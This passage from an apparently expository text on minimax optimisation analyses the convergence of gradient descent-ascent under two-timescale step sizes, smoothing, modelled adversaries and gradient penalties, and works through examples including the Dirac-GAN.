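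The earlier game xy − y²/2 shows how the two parts work together. Φ rose for six steps from (1, −1) when both step sizes were 0.1. The run in the table starts from the same pair and uses simultaneous steps with ηₓ = 0.05, ηᵧ = 0.4 and λ = 1/10.

| Step | x | y | Outer value Φ | Inner gap | Potential V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −1.000 | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.050 | −0.200 | 0.551 | 0.781 | 0.629 |
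| 2 | 1.060 | 0.300 | 0.562 | 0.289 | 0.591 |
| 3 | 1.045 | 0.604 | 0.546 | 0.097 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 1.015 | 0.780 | 0.515 | 0.027 | 0.518 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.874 | 0.476 | 0.005 | 0.477 |

Φ rises for two steps, but the inner gap falls fast enough to lower V. For these step sizes, V falls from every starting pair except the saddle point.

In *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020) use this potential for alternating play, in which the minimiser moves first and the maximiser responds to the new x. They assume that f has a saddle point and satisfies a two-sided PL condition, with constants μ₁ in x and μ₂ in y.

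The minimiser's move lowers Φ by at least (ηₓ/2)‖∇Φ‖², minus (ηₓ/2) times the squared gradient error. It also widens the inner gap, because it lowers the payoff against the current y by roughly ηₓ‖∇ₓf‖². The maximiser's move then multiplies the gap by at most 1 − μ₂/ℓ. The PL condition in y links the two parts, since it implies

‖∇Φ(x) − ∇ₓf(x,y)‖² ≤ (2ℓ²/μ₂)(Φ(x) − f(x,y)).

The weight λ has to balance these effects. If it is too large, the wider gap cancels the progress on Φ. If it is too small, the maximiser's progress is worth too little to offset the gradient error. Yang and colleagues choose

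λ = 1/10, ηᵧ = 1/ℓ and ηₓ = μ₂²/(18ℓ³).

With these values, the maximiser's step closes a fraction μ₂/ℓ = 18ηₓℓ²/μ₂ of the gap. The gradient error offsets at most 17ηₓℓ²/μ₂ of this. Its effect on Φ, which has 1/λ times the gap's weight in V, accounts for 10ηₓℓ²/μ₂, and its effect on the gap itself accounts for at most 7ηₓℓ²/μ₂. At least ηₓℓ²/μ₂ remains, so the gap part of V shrinks.

On the other side, widening the gap uses up at most half of the minimiser's progress on Φ. The PL condition in x turns the rest into a rate, because Φ inherits the condition. At the best reply y*(x), the gradient of f in x is ∇Φ(x), so

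‖∇Φ(x)‖² ≥ 2μ₁(Φ(x) − min over x′ of f(x′, y*(x))) ≥ 2μ₁(Φ(x) − Φ*).

The last step holds because f(x′, y*(x)) is at most Φ(x′) for every x′. Combining both parts gives, for each round,

V(xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − μ₁μ₂²/(36ℓ³)) V(xₜ, yₜ).

Since V shrinks in every round, this result applies to the last iterate, and it covers y as well. Yang and colleagues show that the pair converges to a saddle point and that its squared distance from that point shrinks at the same rate. The rate is slow. If μ₁ = μ₂ = ℓ/10, the timescale ratio is 1,800 and the bound guarantees only that V halves about every 25,000 rounds.

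One of their examples is x² + 3sin²(x)sin²(y) − 4y² − 10sin²(y), which is neither convex in x nor concave in y but has its only saddle point at (0, 0). They also observed that the players may fail to reach a saddle point with equal step sizes, even small ones. Mourrat's equal-speed cycle later confirmed this in continuous time.

*Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Doan, 2021) uses the same potential, with the same weight of 1/10, for simultaneous play in continuous time. The potential falls at least as fast as e^(−t/(20κ²)), which Doan presents as an improvement on the κ³ dependence of Yang and colleagues. The improvement comes from the choice of time unit. When the two PL constants are equal, Doan lets the maximiser move at speed 1/μ. Finite steps of about 1/ℓ would then require about κ steps per unit of time, so the total number of steps would again scale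 as κ³.

A similar potential works when only the inner player satisfies the PL condition. For simultaneous steps with ρ = 16κ², Ha uses Φ + (1/8)(Φ − f), or (9/8)Φ − (1/8)f. The gradient error is at most κ‖∇ᵧf‖, so it raises (9/8)Φ by at most (9/16)ηₓκ²‖∇ᵧf‖². The maximiser's long step more than offsets this, raising the payoff f enough to lower the potential by at least (7/4)ηₓκ²‖∇ᵧf‖². With exact gradients and small enough steps, the potential falls by at least (9/16)ηₓ‖∇Φ‖² at every step, although both Φ and f may rise.

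### Near a solution, a ratio of order κ is enough

All of these proofs use a timescale ratio of order κ², which makes the minimiser very slow. Whether it needs to be so slow depends partly on where play starts.

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, study play that starts close to a stationary pair. They call the pair a strict local minmax equilibrium if it is a local minimax point where the maximum in y and the minimum in x are both strictly curved in every direction. Under mild regularity conditions, they prove that each such equilibrium is stable for all ratios above some finite threshold, and that any other stationary pair is unstable once the ratio is large enough.

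This solves a problem with equal step sizes. With those, play converged to (0, 0) in the game −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, but also in the game with swapped roles, where the maximiser was at a minimum. With a timescale ratio ρ and small enough steps, (0, 0) is stable in the first game for every ρ above 1/4, but in the swapped game only for ρ below 4. At a ratio of 5, play therefore still converges to the good solution but no longer to the bad one.

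Fiez and Ratliff give a way to compute the threshold, but it depends on the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which the trainer does not know in advance. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, find a threshold that depends only on the local condition number. Their hard example is

f(x,y) = −(ℓ/2)x² + ℓxy − (μ/2)y².

The best reply is y = κx, which gives Φ(x) = (ℓ/2)(κ − 1)x², with its minimum at 0. But if y stays at 0, the objective has a maximum at x = 0, so gradient descent moves x away from the solution. Only the maximiser's reply can push x back. The two eigenvalues in the stability test sum to ℓ − ρμ, which is nonnegative when ρ ≤ κ, so play is then unstable for every step size.

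Conversely, Li and colleagues prove that play started near any such equilibrium converges to it when the ratio is 2κ, or cκ for any constant c > 1. At 2κ, play takes about as many steps as gradient descent directly on Φ. A ratio of order κ² would make local convergence slower by a factor of κ.

In the hard example with κ = 10 and small enough steps, play diverges for ratios up to κ = 10. Between 10 and about 380, it spirals in, so Φ keeps rising and falling as x crosses zero. Above about 380, which is close to 4κ², it converges without rotating. Play can therefore converge at a ratio between κ and κ² while Φ still rises repeatedly.

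Step-size ratios used in practice are often much smaller than κ². Li and colleagues trained image-generating GANs successfully with equal step sizes. Lin and colleagues trained robust image classifiers with a ratio of 20 and reached higher test accuracy than a nested scheme with 20 ascent steps per descent step did in the same time. Neither experiment measured κ, so they do not contradict the theory, which concerns the worst case.

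### Far from a solution, the ratio may have to be of order κ²

Local results do not show that play reaches the neighbourhood of a solution. In 2023 Cho and Yun asked whether a guarantee from any starting point requires a ratio of order κ² when the inner player satisfies only the PL condition. In October 2026 Ha proved that it does.

The theorem covers simultaneous and alternating play with exact gradients. For every ratio between 1 and a small constant times κ², and for every sequence of non-increasing steps fixed in advance, there is a game on which

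‖∇Φ(xₜ)‖² ≥ cℓΔ at every step,

where c is a fixed positive constant and Δ is now an upper limit on the initial excess. The outer value in this game is a simple quadratic bowl, which a player with access to ∇Φ could descend easily.

Ha builds the game from √2⟨u,a⟩, where the minimiser controls u and the maximiser controls a, each with two coordinates. Play rotates, as in the game xy, but Φ is infinite unless u = 0. Subtracting ‖a‖² gives Φ(u) = ‖u‖²/2, but it also damps the rotation. To restore the rotation, Ha gives the maximiser two more coordinates, b, and subtracts ½‖R(a,b)‖². For every a, some b makes R zero, so the new term leaves Φ unchanged. Where R is nonzero, the term's gradient pushes a and b, and Ha designs R so that this sustains the rotation without violating the PL condition.

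On the resulting cycle, u moves around the unit circle and a trails the best reply, u/√2, by a quarter turn. The minimiser's gradient √2a is therefore perpendicular to ∇Φ = u, and Φ stays at 1/2. The cycle attracts nearby play, so small finite steps stay close to it. For schedules that begin with larger steps, Ha adds a fifth inner coordinate and chooses a starting point from which those steps lead onto the cycle. The steps never increase, so once they are small they stay small.

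So far, the players use equal steps. To get a cycle when the maximiser's step is ρ times the minimiser's, Ha stretches the y coordinates by a factor of √ρ relative to the x coordinates, which exactly cancels the difference in step size. The stretching also flattens the payoff in y, so the condition number grows to order √ρ. Games with condition number κ can therefore cycle at any step ratio up to a constant times κ².

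This construction relies on the PL condition being weaker than strong concavity. The payoff is affine in u, so strong concavity in the maximiser's variables would make the game convex-concave, and continuous play could never move away from a saddle point. For strongly concave inner problems, the example from Li and colleagues shows that a ratio above κ is necessary, while the proof of Lin and colleagues uses one of order κ². These results do not determine how large the ratio must be within that range.

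### Why tuning the steps cannot remove the cost of noise

Ha combines two further constructions to show that a ratio larger than order κ², the smallest safe choice, does not help with noisy gradients either. If the ascent steps sum to S and the ratio is ρ, the descent steps sum to S/ρ. A separate example covers schedules in which at least about half of the steps are too long for the ascent to be stable.

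In one construction, the objective has a long slope along part of x, with constant gradient G that y does not affect. The minimiser travels a distance of GS/ρ down the slope and lowers Φ by G²S/ρ. If the total available drop is Δ, G² can be of order ρΔ/S without the minimiser reaching the end of the slope, so a slow minimiser can be left with a large gradient. When S/ρ is very small, smoothness limits G² to order ℓΔ.

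In the other construction, noise in y causes a lasting error in x. A simplified version is

ℓza − (ℓ/(2κ))(a² + (a + b + δ)²),

where the minimiser controls z, the maximiser controls a and b, and δ is a small shift caused by noise. The maximiser can cancel the shift through b, so Φ(z) = ℓκz²/2 whatever δ is. But gradient ascent from the origin changes a as well as b. Until b has adjusted, a is negative and pushes z away from its optimum.

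The maximiser adjusts over ascent steps totalling about κ/ℓ. During that time, z moves about ℓδ/ρ per unit of ascent step, so it ends up about κδ/ρ from its optimum. Correcting this error takes ascent steps totalling about ρ/(ℓκ), which is ρ/κ² times the total over which it built up. In the full construction, each noisy step triggers a new shift of this kind in a separate set of coordinates. Over a long enough run, these errors contribute at least order κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT) to the mean squared gradient of Φ.

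The two lower bounds on the mean squared gradient are therefore

ρΔ/S and κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT), up to constants.

Increasing S/ρ lowers the first bound but raises the second. Their product is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T for any S and ρ, so the larger bound is at least √(κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T). Without noise, only the first bound matters. Stable ascent steps add up to at most 8T/ℓ, so the first bound is at least of order ρℓΔ/T, and making ρ larger than necessary only slows training.

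Together with the cycle at smaller ratios, this shows that for small ε the best possible number of steps is of order

κ²ℓΔ/ε² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/ε⁴.

Matching upper bounds hold for both simultaneous and alternating play, so this rate is tight for inner problems that satisfy the PL condition. When noise is the main obstacle, the second term dominates, and doubling κ or halving ε takes 16 times as many steps. For strongly concave inner problems, Lin and colleagues prove a bound that grows as κ³ rather than κ⁴.

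The lower bounds apply to plain gradient steps with a fixed ratio and a non-increasing schedule chosen in advance. Ha constructs the hard game for a given ratio and schedule, so a particular game may allow a much smaller ratio. The proof doesn't cover schedules whose steps sometimes grow or change sign, like those of Shugart and Altschuler, which Ha names as a possible way to do better. Changing the algorithm can help, since smoothed versions of alternating play reduce the κ² and κ⁴ to κ and κ², up to logarithmic factors.

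## When the best reply is not unique or cannot be found

The bounds for a lagging maximiser assume that a small move in x shifts the best reply only slightly. If f is concave in y but not strongly concave, the best reply can jump. In the earlier game xy with y in [−1, 1], any step that takes x across zero, however short, can raise the tracking error from 0 to 2. The condition number κ is infinite, so bounds that grow with κ² guarantee nothing, and the descent lemma does not apply because Φ(x) = |x| has a kink at zero.

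Lin and colleagues rely on two properties of Φ that hold even when the best reply is not unique. If ‖∇ₓf‖ never exceeds G, then Φ changes by at most G times the distance that x moves, even when the best reply jumps. If f is ℓ-smooth, then Φ is weakly convex, meaning that Φ(x) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex. This is because f(x,y) + (ℓ/2)‖x‖² is convex in x for each y, and a maximum of convex functions is convex. Φ can therefore have V-shaped kinks like that of |x|, but not upside-down ones like that of −|x|.

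### The Moreau envelope

A small gradient of Φ is no longer a sensible target. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so an x at distance 0.001 from the solution looks as bad as one at distance 1,000. Lin and colleagues instead measure progress by the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of Φ:

M(x) = min over w of Φ(w) + ℓ‖w − x‖²

For |x| we can work it out by hand, with ℓ = 1. Take x positive. If the best w is also positive, the derivative 1 + 2(w − x) must be zero, so w = x − 1/2. This is possible only if x exceeds 1/2, and the minimum is then x − 1/4. For smaller x, the best w is 0 and the minimum is x². By symmetry,

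M(x) = x² if |x| ≤ 1/2, and |x| − 1/4 otherwise.

The envelope replaces the tip of the V in |x| with a parabola. The minimum value and its location stay the same, and the slope near the minimum is 2x, which shrinks as x approaches zero.

In general, ∇M(x) = 2ℓ(x − ŵ), where ŵ is the minimising w. If ‖∇M(x)‖ ≤ ε, then x lies within ε/(2ℓ) of ŵ, and Φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε at ŵ. So when the envelope gradient is small, x is close to a nearly stationary point of Φ, though Φ may still be steep at x.

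The envelope needs weak convexity, which can fail if f is not smooth in x. Shi and Luo (2026) give ReLU networks as an example in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. Building on work by Goldstein, they accept a point if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance δ of it has norm at most ε. For |x|, any point closer than δ to zero passes, because the slopes 1 and −1 average to zero. Their single-loop method uses only payoff values and targets near-stationarity of f, not of Φ. The computation it needs grows as 1/(δ⁴ε⁶) and as the cube of the number of parameters.

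### Comparing with one reply for a block of steps

To see how a GDA step changes the envelope, insert the old ŵ into the minimum that defines M(xₜ₊₁). Expanding the square and using the smoothness of f gives

M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ M(xₜ) − (ηₓ/4)‖∇M(xₜ)‖² + 2ℓηₓhₜ + ℓηₓ²G²,

where hₜ = Φ(xₜ) − f(xₜ,yₜ) is the inner gap. This inequality has the same form as the one-step inequality for Φ, but the inner gap has taken the place of the tracking error. That helps because the gap need not jump when the best reply does. In the game xy, as x crosses zero, a maximiser still at y = 1 is at distance 2 from its best reply, but it could gain only 2|x| by moving there.

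The remaining task is to bound the average gap. Gradient ascent with step size 1/ℓ on a concave function satisfies, for any fixed y,

f(xₜ,y) − f(xₜ,yₜ₊₁) ≤ (ℓ/2)(‖yₜ − y‖² − ‖yₜ₊₁ − y‖²).

The right-hand side telescopes if y stays the same, but the best reply changes with t. Lin and colleagues therefore cut the run into blocks of B steps and compare every step in a block with the best reply to the x at its start. Over a block, the telescoped sum is at most ℓD²/2, where D is the diameter of the maximiser's choice set. The comparison reply goes out of date as x moves, but after k steps it falls short of the true maximum by at most 2ηₓG²k. Ignoring a smaller term, the average gap is then at most

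ℓD²/(2B) + ηₓG²B.

Long blocks give the maximiser time to catch up, and short ones keep the comparison fresh. The best B makes the two terms equal and bounds the average gap by GD√(2ℓηₓ). Its contribution to the mean of ‖∇M‖² is 8ℓ times as large, so keeping it below ε² requires

ηₓ ≤ ε⁴/(128ℓ³G²D²).

The number of steps is of order 1/(ηₓε²), so it grows as ℓ³G²D²/ε⁶ times the initial excess of M. This is the O(ε⁻⁶) bound of Lin and colleagues, now used mainly as a baseline. As in the strongly concave case, the bound applies to an iterate drawn at random from the run, not to the last one. With noisy gradients, the bound grows to O(ε⁻⁸).

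The bound can be very pessimistic. For xy with y in [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1, the condition above requires a timescale ratio of about 5 million. When the game is played with ηᵧ = 1, x eventually oscillates around zero with an amplitude of about √ηₓ. A ratio of 400 keeps |x| near or below 0.05, which is enough to keep the root-mean-square envelope gradient below 0.1. But the oscillations never stop, so Φ keeps rising and falling.

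### Tying the minimiser to a slow centre

Instead of slowing the minimiser down, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, tie it to a centre u that follows it slowly. They replace the payoff by

K(x,y;u) = f(x,y) + (p/2)‖x − u‖²,

with p large enough to make K strongly convex in x. Each round consists of an alternating GDA step on K, followed by a small move of the centre:

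xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₓ(∇ₓf(xₜ,yₜ) + p(xₜ − uₜ))
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηᵧ∇ᵧf(xₜ₊₁,yₜ), projected onto the choice set
uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + β(xₜ₊₁ − uₜ)

With β = 1 the centre always coincides with x, the pull disappears and the method is alternating GDA.

For f(x,y) = xy, the benefit is easy to see. With u fixed, the minimiser's best reply to y is x = u − y/p. Substituting this into K leaves the maximiser with

d(y;u) = uy − y²/(2p).

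The payoff was linear in y, but when the minimiser plays its best reply, the maximiser faces a strongly concave function d. In general, d need not be strongly concave, but it is always smooth because the minimiser's best reply to y is unique and changes gradually with y.

Let M(u) now be the Moreau envelope with p/2 in place of ℓ, which equals the minimum over x of the maximum over y of K. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use the potential K − 2d + 2M, which we can regroup as

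M + (K − d) + (M − d).

K − d is how much the minimiser could still gain against the current y, and M − d is how much the maximiser could still gain against a minimiser that always answers optimally. Neither is ever negative. The potential is therefore the envelope at the centre plus these two gains.

The table shows play on xy with y in [−1, 1], p = 1, ηₓ = ηᵧ = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The step sizes are larger than the theorem allows, to keep the table short.

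| Step | x | y | Centre u | Outer value Φ | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.682 |
| 4 | 0.128 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.128 | 0.381 |
| 5 | −0.087 | 0.957 | 0.542 | 0.087 | 0.287 |
| 6 | −0.250 | 0.832 | 0.384 | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| 8 | −0.384 | 0.465 | 0.113 | 0.384 | 0.069 |
| 10 | −0.316 | 0.123 | −0.050 | 0.316 | 0.026 |

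Φ more than quadruples between steps 5 and 8, but the potential falls throughout. Play converges to the saddle point, whereas plain alternating GDA would circle it forever.

For general payoffs the potential can rise, because the centre moves before the maximiser has fully adjusted. The resulting error is β times a quantity that shrinks in proportion to the maximiser's last move, whereas the gain from that move shrinks with its square. Near a solution the error can therefore exceed the gain. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues prevent this by taking β of order ε². Each step then lowers the potential by at least order ε⁴ until the pair (x, y) is stationary to within ε, which takes O(ε⁻⁴) steps.

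They do better when the maximiser chooses weights on a finite list of losses, so that Φ is the largest of them. Suppose that, at every stationary pair, each loss with zero weight is strictly below the largest loss. Near a solution, the error then shrinks as fast as the gain, and a small constant β works for every ε, though how small it must be depends on the problem. If the iterates also stay bounded, the potential falls at every step and O(ε⁻²) steps are enough, as for a single player.

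Zhang, Xu and So (September 2026) settled how fast first-order methods can be in the general concave case in *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity*. They keep the moving centre and also subtract (r/2)‖y‖² from the payoff, which gives the maximiser curvature r. In each round, the players take one extragradient step, with momentum for the maximiser, and the centre moves immediately. This takes at most three gradient evaluations. The joint potential is the envelope plus a measure of how far the players are from the current regularised saddle point.

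The choice of r depends on the goal. Subtracting the term changes ∇ᵧf by at most rD, so to find a nearly stationary pair they can afford r = ε/(2D). It changes the envelope's gradient by up to 2D√(ℓr), so a nearly stationary point of Φ requires a smaller r, of ε²/(16ℓD²). With curvature r the method takes about √(ℓ/r)·ℓΔ/ε² steps, where Δ is the initial excess of Φ. Inserting the two values gives orders of

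ℓ^1.5 D^0.5 Δ/ε^2.5 for a nearly stationary pair, and ℓ²DΔ/ε³ for Φ.

Nested methods had already reached these powers of ε, up to logarithmic factors. Zhang, Xu and So also prove matching lower bounds for methods that move only in directions obtained from earlier gradients and projections.

| Method | Steps until Φ is nearly stationary | Steps until the pair is nearly stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GDA with a slow minimiser | 1/ε⁶ | – |
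| Smoothed GDA | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ |
| Extragradient with a moving centre | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^2.5 |
| Lower bound | 1/ε³ | 1/ε^2.5 |

One more decimal digit of accuracy for Φ therefore takes a million times as many steps with the baseline bound and a thousand times as many with the best method. The new guarantee for Φ bounds the expected squared gradient of the envelope at a randomly drawn centre. For pairs, the guarantee applies to the best iterate, which the trainer can identify from gradients already computed.

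When the inner player satisfies the PL condition, smoothing makes the step count grow like κ instead of κ².

### Playing against the algorithm the adversary runs

If f is not concave in y, gradient ascent may stop at a poor local maximum, and computing Φ(x) is NP-hard in general. In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin, Netrapalli and Ratliff change the objective instead. A real adversary runs some algorithm, such as T steps of gradient ascent from a starting point that does not depend on x. Call its output A(x). The minimiser then minimises

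g(x) = f(x, A(x)),

whose gradient is

∇g(x) = ∇ₓf(x, A(x)) + DA(x)·∇ᵧf(x, A(x)).

If the adversary replies to x with A(x), the gradient of g(x) = f(x, A(x)) is ∇ₓf + DA(x)ᵀ∇ᵧf, where the matrix DA(x) describes how the reply changes with x. Automatic differentiation can compute the second term by working back through the adversary's ascent steps. The envelope theorem allows this term to be dropped only at a best reply, which an adversary that stops early has not reached. For example, if f(x, y) = xy − y²/2 and the adversary makes one ascent step of size 0.1 from y = 0, then A(x) = 0.1x and g(x) = 0.095x². The partial gradient ∇ₓf is 0.1x, but the slope of g is 0.19x.

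Since the adversary starts afresh every round, g is a fixed function of x alone, and the trainer has a one-player minimisation problem. If f and A are smooth, so is g, and the descent lemma applies. The theorems also allow random starting points or batches, and an adversary that uses whichever of k algorithms gives the highest payoff. Taking this maximum can make g non-differentiable at some points, but g stays weakly convex.

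The theorems assume that f is bounded and that f, its gradient and its Hessian do not change too fast. The adversary's output and its derivative must not change too fast with x either. Under these assumptions, Fiez and colleagues prove two results:

- Stochastic subgradient descent on g finds a point with a small envelope gradient, in expectation, within O(ε⁻⁴) steps. The envelope of g satisfies the inequality for M above without the inner-gap term, so its expected value falls except for an error of order η².
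- If the adversary's algorithms are deterministic, a proximal method lowers g itself at every step until it stops. It needs about ε⁻³ gradient computations, or ε⁻² with a factor polynomial in k.

Neither method can cycle indefinitely, but the step sizes the theory allows depend on how smooth A is. For T ascent steps with step size η on a general payoff, a change in x can alter the output by up to (1 + ηℓ)ᵀ times as much. With ηℓ = 0.1 and T = 50 this factor is 117, and the bound on how fast DA changes grows with its square. The allowed step sizes therefore shrink exponentially in T. For concave payoffs the factor is only ηℓT, and for strongly concave ones it is κ. Fiez and colleagues expect exponential growth to be rare in practice. The theorems do not cover projected gradient ascent, the standard attack in robust training, because its output can have a kink as a function of x wherever the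 projection starts to act.

A more basic objection is that a low g guarantees nothing against other adversaries. In the earlier game 0.2xy − cos(y), with y in [−2π, 2π], suppose the modelled adversary starts at y = 1 and climbs until it stops. At x = 0 it reaches y = π and gets 1, which is also the true worst case. At x = −1 it stops at y = 2.94 and gets only 0.39, so the minimiser counts the move from 0 to −1 as an improvement of 0.61. But the best reply to x = −1 is y = −3.34, on the other side of a valley, and it yields 1.65, so the move raises Φ by 0.65.

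Adding a second modelled adversary that starts at y = −1 fixes this example, because near x = 0 the better of the two outputs is the true best reply. In high dimensions, the trainer doesn't know where the other peaks are. More starting points bring g closer to Φ from below, but the theorems don't bound the remaining difference.

### An adversary that can only climb

Mangoubi and Vishnoi (2020), in *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium*, restrict the adversary's moves without fixing its algorithm. From its current y, the adversary may travel any distance along a path on which the payoff keeps rising at a rate above ε or curves upwards strongly enough. The greedy maximum is the highest payoff it can reach along such paths. The minimiser looks for an x that is approximately a local minimum of the greedy maximum, with y approximately a local maximum for that x.

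Keswani, Mangoubi and colleagues (2020), in *A Convergent and Dimension-Independent Min-Max Optimization Algorithm*, use a simpler version that only requires the payoff to rise at a rate of at least ε. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random change to x from a proposal distribution Q, for instance a noisy gradient step.
2. Run gradient ascent from the current y against the proposed x until the gradient in y is at most about ε.
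3. If the payoff is now lower than the last accepted one by at least δ/4, accept both the new x and the new y. Otherwise reject both, except for occasional random acceptances that die out over time.
4. Stop after a set number of rejections in a row.

Naive GDA compares payoffs before the maximiser has responded, so it counts gains for the minimiser that the next ascent steps reverse. Here the comparison is made after the maximiser responds. The new y is already nearly stationary, so running the ascent again from it would change nothing, and the accepted payoff is a valid starting value for the next comparison. Once the random acceptances stop, the accepted payoffs fall monotonically. If the payoff stays between −b and b, at most 8b/δ of these payoff-lowering acceptances can occur.

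Keswani and colleagues prove that, for any payoff bounded in this way with an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient, the algorithm succeeds from any starting point with probability at least 9/10. Success means that, at the pair (x, y) it returns, y is nearly stationary and a proposal from Q has probability at most ω of lowering the greedy maximum by more than δ. The number of gradient, payoff and sampling calls is of order b³ℓ³/(δ³ω³ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of parameters. How informative the theorem is depends on how good Q's proposals are, since every x would meet the second condition if Q always proposed leaving x unchanged.

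The version from Mangoubi and Vishnoi does not depend on a proposal distribution, but it needs the Hessian in y and a number of evaluations that grows polynomially with the dimension. The Hessian lets the adversary leave local minima and saddle points, where the gradient vanishes. The greedy maximum can be discontinuous in x even when f is smooth, because a tiny change in x can open or close a rising path. In one of their examples, it jumps by 0.77. They therefore cap the greedy maximum at its current value, average it over Gaussian perturbations of x, and estimate the slope of the result from payoff values. They prove that an equilibrium of this kind exists for every bounded payoff with a Lipschitz Hessian, and that the algorithm finds one with probability at least 9/10.

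These results are consistent with the exponential lower bounds for min-max problems. Those bounds apply to finding approximately stationary pairs when the players are confined to a box, and a greedy equilibrium need not be such a pair.

The objection to a modelled adversary applies here with more force, because the greedy adversary carries its y over from round to round. In 0.2xy − cos(y), suppose play starts at (0, π). As the minimiser lowers x, the maximiser's peak shrinks and its y slides from π towards π/2, but it cannot cross the valley to the better peak. Near x = −5 the peak disappears. A proposal beyond that point frees the maximiser to climb all the way to −2π, so the algorithm rejects it. Training ends near x = −5 with a payoff of about −1.6, where the true worst case is about 5.3. At the starting point it was 1. (The theorems assume bounded payoffs and unconstrained players, but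 a payoff that meets these conditions can have the same shape over this range.)

### Stationary pairs and local minimax points

Two papers from late 2026 keep the original payoff and ask for less than a minimum of Φ. Dong and colleagues look for stationary pairs without assuming concavity. They let the adversary improve y while paying a penalty for distance:

S(x,y) = max over v of f(x,v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖² − f(x,y)

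When p > ℓ, this inner problem is strongly concave and therefore easy to solve. S is never negative and is zero exactly when ∇ᵧf = 0. The trainer then minimises f + ρS over x and y together, so both variables descend the same function.

For xy − y²/2 with p = 2 and ρ = 6, S is (x − y)²/6 and the new objective is

x²/2 + (x − y)²/2.

This function is bowl-shaped, with its minimum at the saddle point. It equals Φ(x) plus the inner gap, much like the potentials for slow minimisers. Here, however, the players descend it directly, so the descent lemma guarantees progress at every step if the trainer solves for v exactly.

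In general, with a large enough fixed ρ, nearly stationary points of the new objective are nearly stationary pairs of f, provided that the region where the objective is low is bounded and a local regularity condition holds. The regularity condition holds if the matrix of second derivatives in y is nonsingular at every point of that region where ∇ᵧf = 0. Dong and colleagues' method then takes about ε⁻² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, even when it solves for v only approximately. The condition does not require the points where ∇ᵧf = 0 to be maxima, so the adversary may end up at a minimum, as in their regression game described earlier.

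Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, exclude such pairs by comparing payoffs, since a zero gradient does not show whether y is at a maximum. After each gradient step, their algorithm draws a random y close to the proposed one and switches to it if the payoff is higher by more than a margin. The margin shrinks with the gradients, so the test can detect a lasting improvement near a false solution without disturbing convergence at a true one. An auxiliary variable that lags behind y damps the rotation that makes simultaneous GDA diverge on xy. In their two test games, play without the comparison converged to a stationary pair at which y was not a local maximum.

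The algorithm is designed to find a calm local minimax point, which is a local minimax point where the maximiser can make up for any small move in x by moving at most a fixed multiple of that distance. If f has bounded second derivatives and its full Hessian is nonsingular at such a point, the algorithm converges to that point from any sufficiently close start. If at least one such point exists and the Hessian is nonsingular at every stationary pair, the algorithm converges to a calm local minimax point with probability 1 from any nonstationary start.

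The global theorem relies on restarting from random positions until one lands near a solution. Hu and Simchi-Levi give no bound on how long this takes and leave the effect of dimension open. The theorem also assumes that a solution exists, which can fail. Without constraints, the only stationary pair of 0.2xy − cos(y) is (0, 0), where the maximiser is at a local minimum, so the game has no local minimax point.

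## What this means for adversarial training

Few adversarial training runs satisfy the assumptions of these theorems, because the payoff comes from neural networks, the gradients are noisy, and the two players' losses often do not sum to zero. Which results still apply depends largely on whether the opponent keeps its parameters between rounds and whether it optimises the exact negative of the other player's loss. GANs, robust classifiers and language models differ in both respects.

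### The Dirac-GAN

The Dirac-GAN is a GAN with one parameter per player. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* uses it as a test case and credits it to Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a single point x, and the discriminator scores points with a straight line of slope −y. With the original GAN loss, the payoff is

f(x,y) = −log(1 + e^(−xy)) − log 2,

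which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. The saddle point is (0, 0), with v* = −2 log 2, or about −1.39. The gradients are those of the game xy, both multiplied by the same positive factor, which is 1/2 near the saddle point. Play therefore circles in continuous time and spirals outwards in finite simultaneous steps.

This payoff is concave in both x and y, so the guarantee for averaged play does not apply. The extragradient proof does apply if the steps are small enough, because the players always move at right angles to the direction of the saddle point.

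Descending the outer value Φ would not help the generator. For any x other than 0, the discriminator can bring the payoff as close to −log 2 as it likes by making y large enough, so Φ is −0.69 everywhere except at x = 0, where it drops to −1.39. A generator descending Φ would therefore have a zero gradient at every other x and could reach 0 only by chance. In actual play, the generator can learn in this game only because the discriminator lags behind its best reply. A strong discriminator nearly eliminates the generator's gradient, which at x = 1 is 0.27 when y = 1 but only 0.0005 when y = 10.

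A gradient penalty fixes both problems. It charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its output, which here is y², so the payoff becomes f(x,y) − (γ/2)y². In continuous time,

½ · d/dt (x² + y²) = −γy².

The distance to the saddle point never grows, and it stops shrinking only while y = 0. Play leaves that line immediately unless x is also 0. The penalty also makes the discriminator's problem γ-strongly concave and makes Φ approximately quadratic near x = 0, where it exceeds its minimum by about x²/(8γ).

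For finite steps, the eigenvalues at the saddle point are (−γ ± √(γ² − 1))/2. With η = 0.1, they give these long-run rates near the solution:

| Penalty weight γ | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12% |
| 0.5 | −2.4% |
| 1 | −5% |
| 10 | −0.25% |

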